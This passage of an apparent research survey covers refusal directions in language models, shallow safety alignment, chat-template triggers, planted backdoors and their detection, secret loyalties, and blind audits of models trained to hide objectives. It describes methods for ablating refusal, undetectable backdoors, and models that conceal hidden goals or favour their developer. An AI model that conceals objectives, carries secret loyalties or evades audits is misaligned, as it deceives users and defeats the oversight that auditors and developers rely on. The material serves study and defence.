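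$$\mathbf{r} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x\in H}\mathbf{h}(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\mathbf{h}(x)$$

Here *H* is the set of harmful requests, *S* is the set of harmless ones and **h**(*x*) is the activation for request *x*.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers. Two harmful requests give (5, 4) and (3, 8), which average (4, 6), and two harmless ones give (0, 3) and (2, 1), which average (1, 2). The difference between the averages, **r**, is (3, 4). Its length is 5, so its direction is (0.6, 0.8). An activation's position along this direction is 0.6 times its first number plus 0.8 times its second. The harmful requests lie at 6.2 and 8.2, and the harmless ones lie at 2.4 and 2.0. Adding **r** to the harmless activation (0, 3) gives (3, 7), which moves its position from 2.4 to 7.4, between the two harmful requests.

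*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) used this method to study whether a direction in a model's activations causes refusal, not only whether the two are correlated. Removing the component of the activations along that direction made chat models stop refusing many harmful requests, and adding the direction made them refuse harmless ones. The paper concluded that, in each model studied, a single direction was necessary and sufficient for refusal.

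The method does not establish what the direction represents. The model refuses the harmful requests, so the difference between the averages mixes the recognition of harm with the decision to refuse.

### Recognising harm and refusing

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished harmfulness from refusal in a model's activations by studying harmful requests it answered and harmless ones it refused. Activations grouped by whether the request was harmful at the last token of the user's instruction, and by whether the model would refuse at the last token before the answer.

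The researchers then estimated one direction for harm and another for refusal. Adding either to a harmless request made the model refuse it. To distinguish the two, they appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". The harm result is more convincing, because a direction that only promoted refusal would have favoured "No". The refusal result is ambiguous, since that direction may promote words like "No" regardless of what the model has computed about harm.

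Harmful fine-tuning seems to break the link between recognising harm and refusing, while leaving recognition intact. Zhao and colleagues found the harm signal largely unchanged in models they had fine-tuned to accept harmful instructions. The refusal direction is less stable and, according to *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025), drifts gradually during later instruction tuning, mostly in the deeper layers. A single refusal may have been enough to repair some of the damaged models described earlier because they could still recognise harm and only the link to refusal had to be restored. As a defence, *HARC* (2026) fine-tunes models to couple the harm and refusal directions.

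Pretraining appears to supply much of the recognition. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, tracked recognition and refusal through the published training stages of OLMo-3 7B using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The directions that separate moral from neutral text formed during pretraining, and after post-training they still had a similarity of 0.757 to their earlier form. The refusal direction in the finished model had a similarity of only 0.155 to its pretrained form. This is low, but above the 0.070 that random directions with matching statistics rarely exceed, so the pretrained model had at most a weak precursor of refusal.

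*Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, an exploratory study of the same model family, suggests the same conclusion, although harmfulness is narrower than moral content. Harm directions from late pretraining had a modest effect on the finished model, of the kind expected, and those from any stage of post-training had a much larger one.

These results fit the earlier suggestion that a few refusals can be enough when a model already represents harm. But the link from moral knowledge to refusal may be narrow. In OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson copied parts of the activations between the requests in each of 42 matched pairs. Copying more of the moral content changed the model's moral judgments further, but in the end it affected refusal no more than a single harm direction did. A model could therefore judge an act to be wrong and still help with it. Other model families may differ, since a similar test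 on Llama 3.1 8B suggested that its refusals depend on broad moral content.

The single direction is also a simplification. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues estimated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of unclear requests and of tasks beyond the model's abilities. The directions differed, and those for safety refusals were more like each other than like the rest. Yet adding any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. The researchers attribute this to a core of features that all the refusals share, while other features shape the style of each kind.

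### Shallow safety alignment

Safety training also concentrates its effect in one part of the answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* compares a safety-trained model with an untrained counterpart at each token *k* of an answer, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D_k = \sum_{v} p_{\text{safe}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{safe}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{p_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

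The sum runs over every possible next token *v*, given the request *x* and the answer so far. $D_k$ is zero when both models make the same predictions.

Suppose the safe model begins a refusal with probability 0.98 and the other model with probability 0.10. If "refuse" and "answer" are the only options, the divergence at the first token is 0.98 ln(0.98/0.10) + 0.02 ln(0.02/0.90), or about 2.16. Suppose instead that both models have written twenty tokens of a harmful answer, and the safe model then switches to a refusal with probability 0.02 and the other with probability 0.01. The divergence at that point is about 0.004.

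Real models show this pattern. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) summarises the finding that the divergence is heavily concentrated in the first few tokens and then drops sharply, which is called shallow safety alignment. The paper calls the opening tokens of a refusal "safety trigger tokens" because once the model has written them, the rest of the refusal follows. This uses "trigger" more loosely than usual, since the model writes the trigger itself.

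The data-based remedy is to add training examples in which the refusal begins partway through a harmful answer. Ordinary safety data always puts the refusal at the start, so position becomes an accidental cue, and the added examples break that link. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested the remedy by giving models a harmful answer already in progress and checking whether they stopped. After 500 tokens of harmful text, the original Gemma 2 9B refused in at most 1.3% of cases on four benchmarks, while a version trained with the remedy refused in 47% to 61%. The trained version also refused 12.8% of harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 14.0% for the original. But its refusals of harmful answers became rarer as the harmful text grew longer, which suggests that the training moved the limit on refusal further into the answer without removing it.

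### Whether the chat template is a trigger

Developers wrap every conversation in a chat template, a set of markers that show where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins, so the same text comes just before every answer. If refusals depend on these markers, the template would be an unintended trigger.

Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, found signs of this in six safety-trained models. When a request was harmful, many attention heads shifted their attention from the instruction to the markers after it. The researchers then used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another and measures the change in output. Copying activations from a harmless request into a harmful one made the model more likely to comply, and the effect was much larger at the markers than in the instruction. In a post about the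 harmfulness study, its lead author likewise reports that models refuse harmful instructions much less often without the closing markers.

Patching alone is weak evidence for a trigger. The markers come after the request, so their activations already summarise it, and replacing those activations should affect almost any decision about the answer. Repeating the experiment on a behaviour unrelated to safety would show how much of the effect is specific to refusal.

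Zhang and colleagues ran a more direct test by inserting the marker that opens the assistant's turn into the middle of harmful answers. With the marker, Claude Sonnet 4 refused to continue more than 95% of the time, even after 500 harmful tokens, compared with less than 25% after 100 harmful tokens without it. Most of the other well-aligned models also exceeded 95% with the marker. A simple classifier detected harmfulness from the activations at the inserted marker with over 99.5% accuracy, well above its accuracy at the last token of the answer.

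The marker is at most part of the trigger for refusal, because it also precedes every helpful answer. The model refuses when the marker and signs of harm occur together. Every chat example in training contains the template, so the model doesn't learn from that data to refuse without it. The shallow-alignment result may reflect the same dependence, since an answer starts right after the marker. To separate the effect of the template from that of position, researchers could train models on refusals at the start of answers in many templates, or in none, and then repeat both tests.

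### How a planted trigger works inside a model

The most detailed measurements of planted behaviour come from Gaperon, a family of French and English models whose developers planted harmless triggers during pretraining. Each trigger is a sequence of three Latin words that switches the output from English to French or German.

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) tested whether the triggers use the attention heads that normally encode the output language. They patched each head's activation from a prompt with the real trigger into a prompt with a fake trigger of the same length, and ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the right continuation. For a second ranking, they patched from prompts in the target language into English prompts, without any triggers. They compared the top ten heads in each ranking using the Jaccard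 index, which is the number of heads the two lists share divided by the number of distinct heads across them.

Across models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, the index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, meaning three to six of the ten heads were the same. The index expected by chance is less than 0.01. The most important shared head also produced similar output for the trigger and for ordinary text in the same language. When the researchers disabled the shared heads, German text became harder for the models to predict, with or without the trigger. Disabling them had no significant effect for French in the two larger models, perhaps because French was so common in their training data. The evidence that the shared heads cause the switch is therefore stronger for German.

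An overlapping team followed the French trigger through the 8B model layer by layer. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, describe this path:

1. In layers 3 to 7 of 32, many attention heads gather the trigger's tokens into the last position of the prompt. No head contributes more than about 3% of the effect.
2. In the middle layers the signal stays at that position. In layers 17 to 26, classifiers that recognise ordinary French label the activation as English, although replacing it at any layer prevents the switch.
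3. In the last layer, the MLP turns the signal into French words and contributes about 62% of the effect.

This limits the claim of reuse. The model produces French with its usual mechanisms, but the signal between the cue and the output takes a different form from ordinary French. Kulumba and colleagues call this hidden signal orthogonal, or at right angles, to the natural French direction. But they concede that the French direction is poorly defined in most of those layers, so the measurements show only that the classifiers miss the signal.

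The model also learned a broader condition than its developers had planted. Four of the five other orders of the three words triggered the switch at least 96% of the time, and the fifth, full reversal, triggered it 70% of the time. Mixing up the tokens within the words mostly stopped the switch.

### How concentrated refusal is

A direction in the activations does not show which weights produce it. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) looked for those weights by transplanting weights from a safety-trained model into a version of the same model without that training. Their largest test used a 7B reasoning model with 28 layers. It included 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, all of which the safety-trained model refused and the other version answered.

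| Weights transplanted | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| All attention weights | 8 | 2 |
| All MLP weights | 61 | 33 |
| MLP weights in layers 8–11 | 13 | 1 |
| All weights in the first half | 24 | 4 |
| All weights in the second half | 44 | 7 |

The researchers conclude that refusal is localised in MLPs, especially in layers 8 to 11. This four-layer block was the best single choice in all six searches, across two pairs of models and three benchmarks. But it restored only 13 refusals out of 100, so it can't be where refusal is stored. The comparison with attention is also uneven, because MLPs hold most of the weights in such models. The table better supports the view that safety training changes MLPs throughout the network and that the changes work together. Their effects did not simply add up, since six of the seven blocks restored 64 refusals and all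 seven restored 61. The MLP weights also brought back many of the mistaken refusals.

Safety behavior looks more compact in other measurements. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) restored 90% of safety performance by intervening on about 5% of neurons, the individual units inside MLPs. Many of these neurons also mattered for helpfulness, which required a different pattern of activity. The two studies are compatible, because changing neurons' activity directly can supply a signal that many weights would otherwise have to produce together.

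The training method also affects how concentrated refusal is within a model. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to train three pretrained models to refuse: supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning with written reasoning before each safety decision, and preference training. They then used patching to measure how much each component affected refusal. In Llama 3.1 8B, the largest effect after plain fine-tuning came from an attention head that worked against refusal (−0.33 on a normalised scale). After training with reasoning, one MLP dominated (+0.90), and after preference training the effect was spread over many MLPs. In Gemma 2 9B, plain fine-tuning and preference training both gave nearly uniform effects across the components tested.

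In all three models, the refusal directions from plain fine-tuning and preference training also resembled each other more than either resembled the direction from training with reasoning. The paper describes the comparison as using matched data, but the preference-trained models were trained on a different set of 11,179 prompts, so some of the differences may come from the data. The ranking of components in Gemma was also unstable for the two methods without reasoning. Still, the results show that refusal has no single standard circuit.

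### Compact, reused or the same

The measurements support compactness in a limited sense. One direction can control refusal, and the French trigger passes through a single token position, but many heads detect the trigger and many weights contribute to refusal. The single position is also not distinctive, because a model predicts its next token from the last position whatever the behaviour. Ordinary choice of language also depends heavily on a small set of heads, so compactness is weak evidence that a behaviour resembles a backdoor.

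There is better evidence for reuse, but the two behaviours reuse different things. The language trigger reuses the model's existing mechanism for writing French, but it needs a new detector because an arbitrary string of Latin words had no significance to the model before poisoning. Refusal reuses the model's existing recognition of harm, while the direction that controls refusal is mostly new. This would help explain why a trigger can be so exact while refusals spread to harmless requests. The trigger's detector is learned from examples of one sequence, but refusal depends on what the model already classified as harmful and on accidental cues in the safety data.

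None of these studies establishes that backdoors and refusals are the same kind of object. The detailed work on triggers covers one model family and a harmless payload, and Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors work the same way. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* reports that attention heads in backdoored models become unusually similar when a trigger is present. This may indicate a difference between backdoors and refusals, but only if ordinary refusals don't show the same pattern. Differences in training method could also be mistaken for differences in purpose, as the three methods of Nguyen and colleagues suggest.

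A protective backdoor such as BackdoorAlign would allow a fairer test, because one model then refuses for two reasons, a secret prompt and the harm in a request. Researchers could start with a model that answers harmful requests, train one copy to refuse them when the secret prompt is present, train a second copy in ordinary refusal with the same method, and estimate the refusal direction in each. If the directions match just before the answer but only the ordinary refusals depend on the harm direction, the two behaviours share an output but differ in how the model detects the cue. If the directions also match in earlier layers, the case that the backdoor and ordinary refusal are the same kind of thing would be much stronger.

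## Formal results on telling planted behaviour from intended behaviour

The simplest way to look for a hidden behaviour is to give the model many inputs and read its answers. A short calculation shows how easily this misses a rare cue. Several theorems address whether any other test could do better.

### What random testing misses

If a cue occurs in a fraction *e* of test inputs, the probability that *n* independent random tests all miss it is

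$$(1-e)^n \approx \exp(-en).$$

If *e* is one in a million, the chance that 100,000 tests all miss the cue is about 90%. A tester would need about three million inputs for a 95% chance of including the cue at least once, while a service that handles a billion requests would receive it about a thousand times. If the behaviour appears in only half of the inputs that contain the cue, the tester needs twice as many inputs for the same chance of seeing the behaviour.

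Random testing can miss a rare safe behaviour just as easily as a rare attack. Suppose a developer trains a model to alert a human when a conversation shows signs of a particular emergency, and one conversation in a million shows them. In 100,000 random tests, the model would probably never face such a conversation. The results would then look the same whether the training had worked, had failed, or had been undone by a customer's fine-tuning. Because the developer knows the cue, they can write a hundred such conversations and test the behaviour directly. They cannot do this for behaviour nobody planned, such as a refusal that depends on an accidental phrase.

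Better sampling helps when the tester knows what behaviour to look for. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a rare failure, defined in advance, by repeatedly shifting effort towards unfinished answers that seem more likely to end in it. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests methods for drawing transcripts that show a given behaviour. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from small evaluations to larger deployments, assuming that users' queries will resemble the evaluation queries. An attacker breaks that assumption by supplying the trigger only after release. If the trigger is ten tokens chosen at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, a random guess has a 1 in 10⁵⁰ chance of matching it, so random testing has almost no chance of finding it.

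### Why a trigger can look like an ordinary feature

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that a defender who has the training data cannot find planted examples in it without making assumptions about the data or the attack. The researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. Classifiers trained on the altered dataset were more likely to label a picture "cat" if it contained a hat. But people who photograph their cats in hats could have produced much the same dataset. If the two datasets are identical, a detector that uses only the data must give the same result for both, so it either misses the attack or raises a false alarm.

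Sometimes an attacker doesn't have to change the training data. Adding a small picture of a tennis ball to an image can make a classifier trained on unmodified ImageNet label the image "tennis ball". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) also describes natural counterparts of planted backdoors in unpoisoned image models.

The experiments used images, but the argument also applies to text. A fine-tuning dataset might contain only refusals for requests in some odd format. A developer who had seen attacks in that format could have written it, and so could an attacker who wants the model to turn away legitimate customers.

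Existing defences therefore rely on assumptions, for example that the trigger is small or that poisoned examples form a separate cluster in the model's activations. Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different one, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They define the strength of a feature as

$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k),$$

where *g*(*k*) is the model's average performance on new examples with the feature after training on exactly *k* examples that have it. A feature is strong if one more example changes the model a lot. This suits attacks, since an effective trigger has to be strong. But it would also flag an effective safety measure, such as the 11 refusals that BackdoorAlign ties to a secret prompt. Estimating strength directly is also expensive. For one illustration, the researchers trained 100,000 small image classifiers on random halves of a dataset, though their practical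 detector uses a cheaper approximation.

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove a similar result in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*. No detector can work against every possible attacker unless the data can take very few different values. They stress that detection can still succeed when the defender knows something about the attack.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

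*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a more powerful attacker, who runs the whole training process. In the paper's example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing it slightly, without the bank noticing.

The first construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures. A private key produces a signature for a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The company adds a signature checker to the classifier. The checker treats small details of an application, such as the last digits of the loan amount, as a possible signature on the rest, and a valid signature changes the decision. A bank that can only submit applications and read the decisions (black-box access) can't feasibly find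 any input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. Seeing some signed applications doesn't help the bank forge another. The proof assumes nobody can forge signatures in a reasonable time.

This doesn't hide the checker from someone who can read the network (white-box access). The researchers give two other constructions for that case, both for simple networks with one layer of random features. The company uses the agreed algorithm and data, but replaces some of the random starting numbers with numbers that contain a hidden pattern. If certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient algorithm can tell the result from an honestly trained network, even with the weights and the training data.

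Neither white-box construction applies to language models trained in the usual way, but later work has come closer. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the approach to modern image classifiers, including transformers, the type of network used in language models. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) prove a stronger kind of undetectability for deep networks, under which even unlimited computing power hardly helps to tell honest weights from backdoored ones. Their proof requires a first layer of random numbers that training never changes, and limits on how sharply the later layers respond to their input. They also describe earlier constructions for language models, which are far from practical and require even the honest models to contain deliberately scrambled circuits.

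The bank could instead ask for proof that the company trained the classifier correctly. Goldwasser and colleagues note that such a proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, because their white-box attacks change only those numbers. Such a proof would help a client who specifies the training and only rents the computers, but would help much less when the provider also decides how to train the model, as developers of language models do.

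### When a defender can succeed

A defender may not need to find the trigger in advance. It could be enough to recognise the trigger when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this problem as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function *f*, which answers 0 or 1.
2. Chance picks the trigger *x*\* from that distribution.
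3. The attacker chooses an altered function *f*\*, which must differ from *f* on the trigger and on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

The defender sees the complete description of the function and can collect its answers to random inputs. With unlimited computing power, the best probability of winning that the defender can guarantee is

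$$\max\Big(\tfrac12,\; 1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\Big),$$

where *d* is the VC dimension of the class of functions the attacker may choose from. This is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible combination of answers, so it measures how flexible the class is.

To check an input, the defender trains a new function on about 1/(5ε) random inputs labelled by the suspect function. Inputs with altered outputs are so rare that this sample will usually contain none, so the new function tends to give the original function's answer on the input being checked. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote. If the vote disagrees with the suspect function, the input is probably a trigger.

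When ε is one in a million, each sample has about 200,000 inputs. If the VC dimension is 100, the proof limits the chance of a wrong verdict to about 0.15%. Rarity makes random testing ineffective, but it helps the defender here because an inflexible class has few functions that make an exception for one input in a million. If the VC dimension is 100,000, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. Large language models are so flexible that the theorem offers them no useful protection.

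Limits on computing power change the result. An efficient defence exists for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. For general circuits (programs built from simple logical steps), Christiano and colleagues prove under cryptographic assumptions that no efficient defence exists, because an attacker can scramble the program. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce that kind of scrambling, though it might produce a looser kind.

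The trigger must be chosen at random. If the functions each answer 1 on a single input and 0 everywhere else, an attacker who knew the trigger beforehand could choose an original that answers 1 there and an altered version that answers 1 somewhere else. Whether given the original or the altered version, the defender would see a function with one exception and an input that isn't the exception. The attacker would have removed an exception at the trigger rather than adding one, and nothing in the function would reveal this. If the missing exception was a rare safe behaviour, the defender could recognise the loss only by knowing what the original was supposed to do.

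### What poisoned data cannot hide

The undetectable backdoors all require control over the weights or the training process. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that someone who only plants examples is in a weaker position.

Let *V*(*x*) be 1 if input *x* contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. The attacker teaches the model this rule through a set *S* of labelled examples. With few errors, the trained model gives the payload when *V*(*x*) is 1 and withholds it when *V*(*x*) is 0, so the training procedure is a method for learning *V* from examples. A defender with a similar set of labelled examples can run the same procedure and recover the rule about as accurately. Poisoning can't install a rule that is too complex to learn from examples.

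Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker and the defender each got the same amount of labelled data, including 10,000 inputs with the trigger. The attacker trained a model to give a fixed reply when the trigger was present, and the defender trained another to detect the trigger. The table shows how accurately each model separated new inputs with the trigger from those without it, where guessing would score 50%.

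| Trigger | Attacker's model | Defender's model |
|---|---|---|
| A high number at one secret position in a list | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| A secret weighted sum of the whole list | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| A sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| A writing style | 79% | 80% |
| A statistical pattern of words | 90% | 88% |

This is the formal result that most directly covers trained language models, and it favours the defender. But the defender needs examples of the trigger, and Kaneko leaves open how to get them in general. In one test, a program that searches for inputs likely to produce a known payload found good enough examples when the trigger combined up to eight strings, but most runs failed with ten.

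The proof does not depend on the payload's purpose, so it also applies to safety behaviour taught through labelled examples. An outside auditor with as many suitable examples as the developer used should be able to reconstruct when the model refuses. But the guarantee covers only inputs like those in training, so it does not extend to the troublesome conditions the developer did not intend, such as when a model behaves well in conversation but not in agent tasks.

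Taken together, these results give the developer far more power to hide a behaviour than an outsider who plants text on the web.

### Removal without detection

A defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without knowing whether one exists. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea from an old method for correcting unreliable programs.

Suppose a program adds whole numbers modulo *n* but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute *x* + *y*, a user picks a random number *u*, uses the program to compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then uses it again to add the two results. All three answers are correct at least 55% of the time, so repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result almost always gives the right sum. An attacker who corrupted one particular sum would gain almost nothing, because the user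 hardly ever enters that sum directly.

Similar proofs exist for cases where the correct answers nearly follow a linear function, a polynomial or certain other simple patterns. Most of what a language model does has no such structure, and nobody knows how to recover the right reply to a request by combining replies to other, randomly chosen requests.

The method replaces the suspect model's answers with those of a "canonical" model, one the defender would trust. This would remove a hidden safety behaviour as well as a hidden attack, unless the canonical model also had the safety behaviour. Whoever chooses the canonical model therefore decides which behaviours count as legitimate.

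### Intent and authority

None of these results gives a test for whether a behaviour is legitimate. A successful defender finds a difference from an original model, an unusual feature, or a rule that links a cue to a response. A model trained with BackdoorAlign's secret prompt has all three.

No test of the weights alone could tell planted behaviour from intended behaviour, because the same training, with the same data and random numbers, produces identical weights whether or not the developer gave permission. In a mathematical example from Bogdanov and colleagues, the backdoor is a secret list of numbers that can be added to any input while barely changing the output. An attacker could use it to make very different inputs look alike to the model. The trainer could also publish it as proof of having trained the model, since nobody else could feasibly find such a list. Honestly trained networks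 of the same kind also contain such lists, but nobody knows them, so it is the trainer's knowledge that makes a network backdoored.

A model's weights can still provide evidence of intent. For example, a payload that sends stored passwords to an unknown server is hard to explain innocently. But this inference depends on what people know about passwords and servers, and many payloads are more ambiguous.

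Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, define integrity as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications" that could compromise a model's behaviour. This definition covers secret modifications even when they are authorised. An important example is a secret loyalty. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* uses this term when someone has intentionally made a model advance a particular actor's interests without disclosing this to users, operators or auditors. The actor could be a government, a company or an executive at the developer itself.

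That definition includes intention, which can be hard to establish. In July 2025, people found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said that this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. If so, the behaviour was not a secret loyalty, though it would have been one if xAI had deliberately trained it, even with the same weights.

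### Criteria for legitimate conditional behaviour

If we can't judge legitimacy from the weights, we have to judge it from the circumstances of the training. The table applies six possible criteria to two cases. In the first, a company uses a secret prompt to strengthen refusals. In the second, a model's developer has secretly trained it to favour the developer, for example when users ask about competitors or proposed regulation.

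| Criterion | Secret safety prompt | Developer's undisclosed loyalty to itself |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to install it | Yes | Yes, if the company decided on it |
| Disclosure | Possible without publishing the prompt | No |
| Agreement with a published specification | Yes, if the specification calls for these refusals | No, unless the wording is vague |
| Relevance of the cue | No, for random tokens | Disputable |
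| Traceable data | Yes, if the company keeps records | Perhaps, but only inside the company |
| A known way to remove it | Yes | Only for the developer |

Whether the developer authorised the training doesn't separate the two cases. Data poisoning by definition lacks the developer's consent, and a developer has the right to train its own model, so training the model to be loyal to the developer isn't data poisoning. Authority does matter within a company. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* warns that a chief executive could instil loyalties that others can't detect, and one who does this for personal benefit may have no authority from the company.

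Whether a developer discloses the behaviour, rather than the key, separates the cases better. A company can announce that a hidden prompt strengthens refusals, and show the prompt to an auditor under confidentiality, without revealing it to attackers. If a developer disclosed in the same way that its model was loyal to it, the loyalty would no longer be secret.

A published specification gives others a standard for judging the disclosed behaviour. But the developer writes the specification and could include a clause telling the model to protect the company's interests. The behaviour would then pass this criterion without becoming fair to users, though people could see the clause and object. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with open loyalties, while secret ones are designed to escape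 them.

Relevance separates planted behaviour from intended behaviour only in some cases. The secret prompt fails this criterion because random tokens have nothing to do with harm. But a question about a competitor is relevant to an answer about that competitor, so a model trained to mislead users about the competitor would pass. The criterion works only if the cue has to justify the different answer, as harm justifies a refusal but the developer's profit doesn't justify misleading a user.

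Records of the training data can show who added which examples and why, and Banerjee and Aarne recommend making such records auditable. Christiano and colleagues note that information about how someone built a function can make detection easy even when examining the finished function reveals nothing. But a developer that hides a loyalty can also withhold the records, so this criterion works only if an auditor has the right to see them. Even complete records may be hard to interpret, because individually harmless examples can add up to a harmful condition.

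Knowing how to remove a behaviour limits the damage if the people in charge were wrong to install it, but doesn't make the behaviour legitimate, since an attacker may also know how to remove it. The company can stop adding the secret prompt or retrain the model to give ordinary answers after it, while users who suspect a hidden loyalty can do neither.

Disclosure and a specification therefore matter most, and the others mainly help to check them. Disclosure also makes testing more effective. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) trained models to encourage extreme actions in favour of one politician, but only when users held views that would benefit that politician. The behaviour appeared in about 70% of the intended conversations, so someone who could reproduce those conversations would have only about a 0.2% chance of missing it in five independent tries.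 Yet five simple methods of questioning never exposed the loyalty when auditors didn't know who the politician was, even if they knew the activating condition. When they did know, the highest success rate was only 17%.

Loyalty that a developer trains into its own model should be somewhat easier to look for, because auditors can guess that it would benefit the developer. They could ask the model matched questions about the developer and its competitors and compare the answers. If the answers differed consistently, the auditors would still have to ask the developer why, and check its explanation against the training records.

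## Audits of altered models and observations of deployed ones

The formal results rule out a detector that works on every possible model, but a detector could still catch most of the hidden behaviours that people actually train. To measure this, researchers plant a behaviour in a model and ask an auditor to find it without saying what it is. Deployed models are harder to judge, because nobody outside the developer knows whether they have hidden behaviours.

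### Blind audits for hidden objectives

In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a reward-hacking objective and conceal it, then gave the model to four teams of human auditors. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams found the objective. Human audits are hard to repeat, since a team that has learned the answer can't take the test again. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor and trained 56 models for it to investigate.

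The models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half the models learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrate it, and half from synthetic documents that describe it. The researchers then used one of two methods to train each model not to admit its behaviour when asked. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each run with ten guesses about the model's behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

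The agent had neither the original model nor the training data, and knew only that there was a behaviour to find. Using only ordinary conversation, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. That tool uses another language model to write many varied openings of plain text, which the audited model continues outside the chat format. Tools that read or alter the model's activations did worse overall than the best tool, though they helped with some models.

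The agent's success rate depended heavily on how the model had been trained, so a high rate on one kind of altered model is a poor guide to the rate on another. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing it. On models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, it succeeded in 22.2% of runs, and no tool beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

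Behaviours that appeared only under a narrow condition were sometimes easy to expose with the right tool. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. Plain conversation rarely revealed this, but when a tool made the model write the user's side of a conversation, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The auditing agent followed up on this and identified the behaviour in 14 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 15 of 16 on another.

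Every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, so these figures measure hits but not false alarms. The list of "concerning" behaviours also includes strong concern for animal welfare, which makes the model withhold information from users who might harm animals. The agent found this behaviour in 60 of 64 runs using only conversation. Brazilek and Tidmarsh had trained a similar concern into a model as an improvement. The audit could establish that the behaviour was present, but the benchmark's designers chose to call it a defect.

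### Probes for a trigger in use

An auditor who can't find a trigger in advance may still be able to notice when someone uses it. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the activations of Hubinger and colleagues' sleeper agents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the probes detected when the models were about to behave badly with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the chance that a probe gives a random triggered prompt a higher score than a random normal one.

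The probes achieved this even when trained on generic pairs of contrasting texts that didn't contain the trigger. The method needs access to the model's activations and a rough idea of the payload, but not the original model or the poisoned data. It may have worked partly because the sleeper agents' training repeatedly contrasted one behaviour with the trigger and another without it, which rewards a clear internal signal for the difference. A conditional behaviour that arises by accident may leave a fainter signal.

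### Comparing a model with its original

Fine-tuning changes a model's activations even on text that has nothing to do with the training data. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, used this to work out what a model had been trained on. They ran 10,000 samples of ordinary text through the model before and after fine-tuning and averaged the difference at each of the first five tokens:

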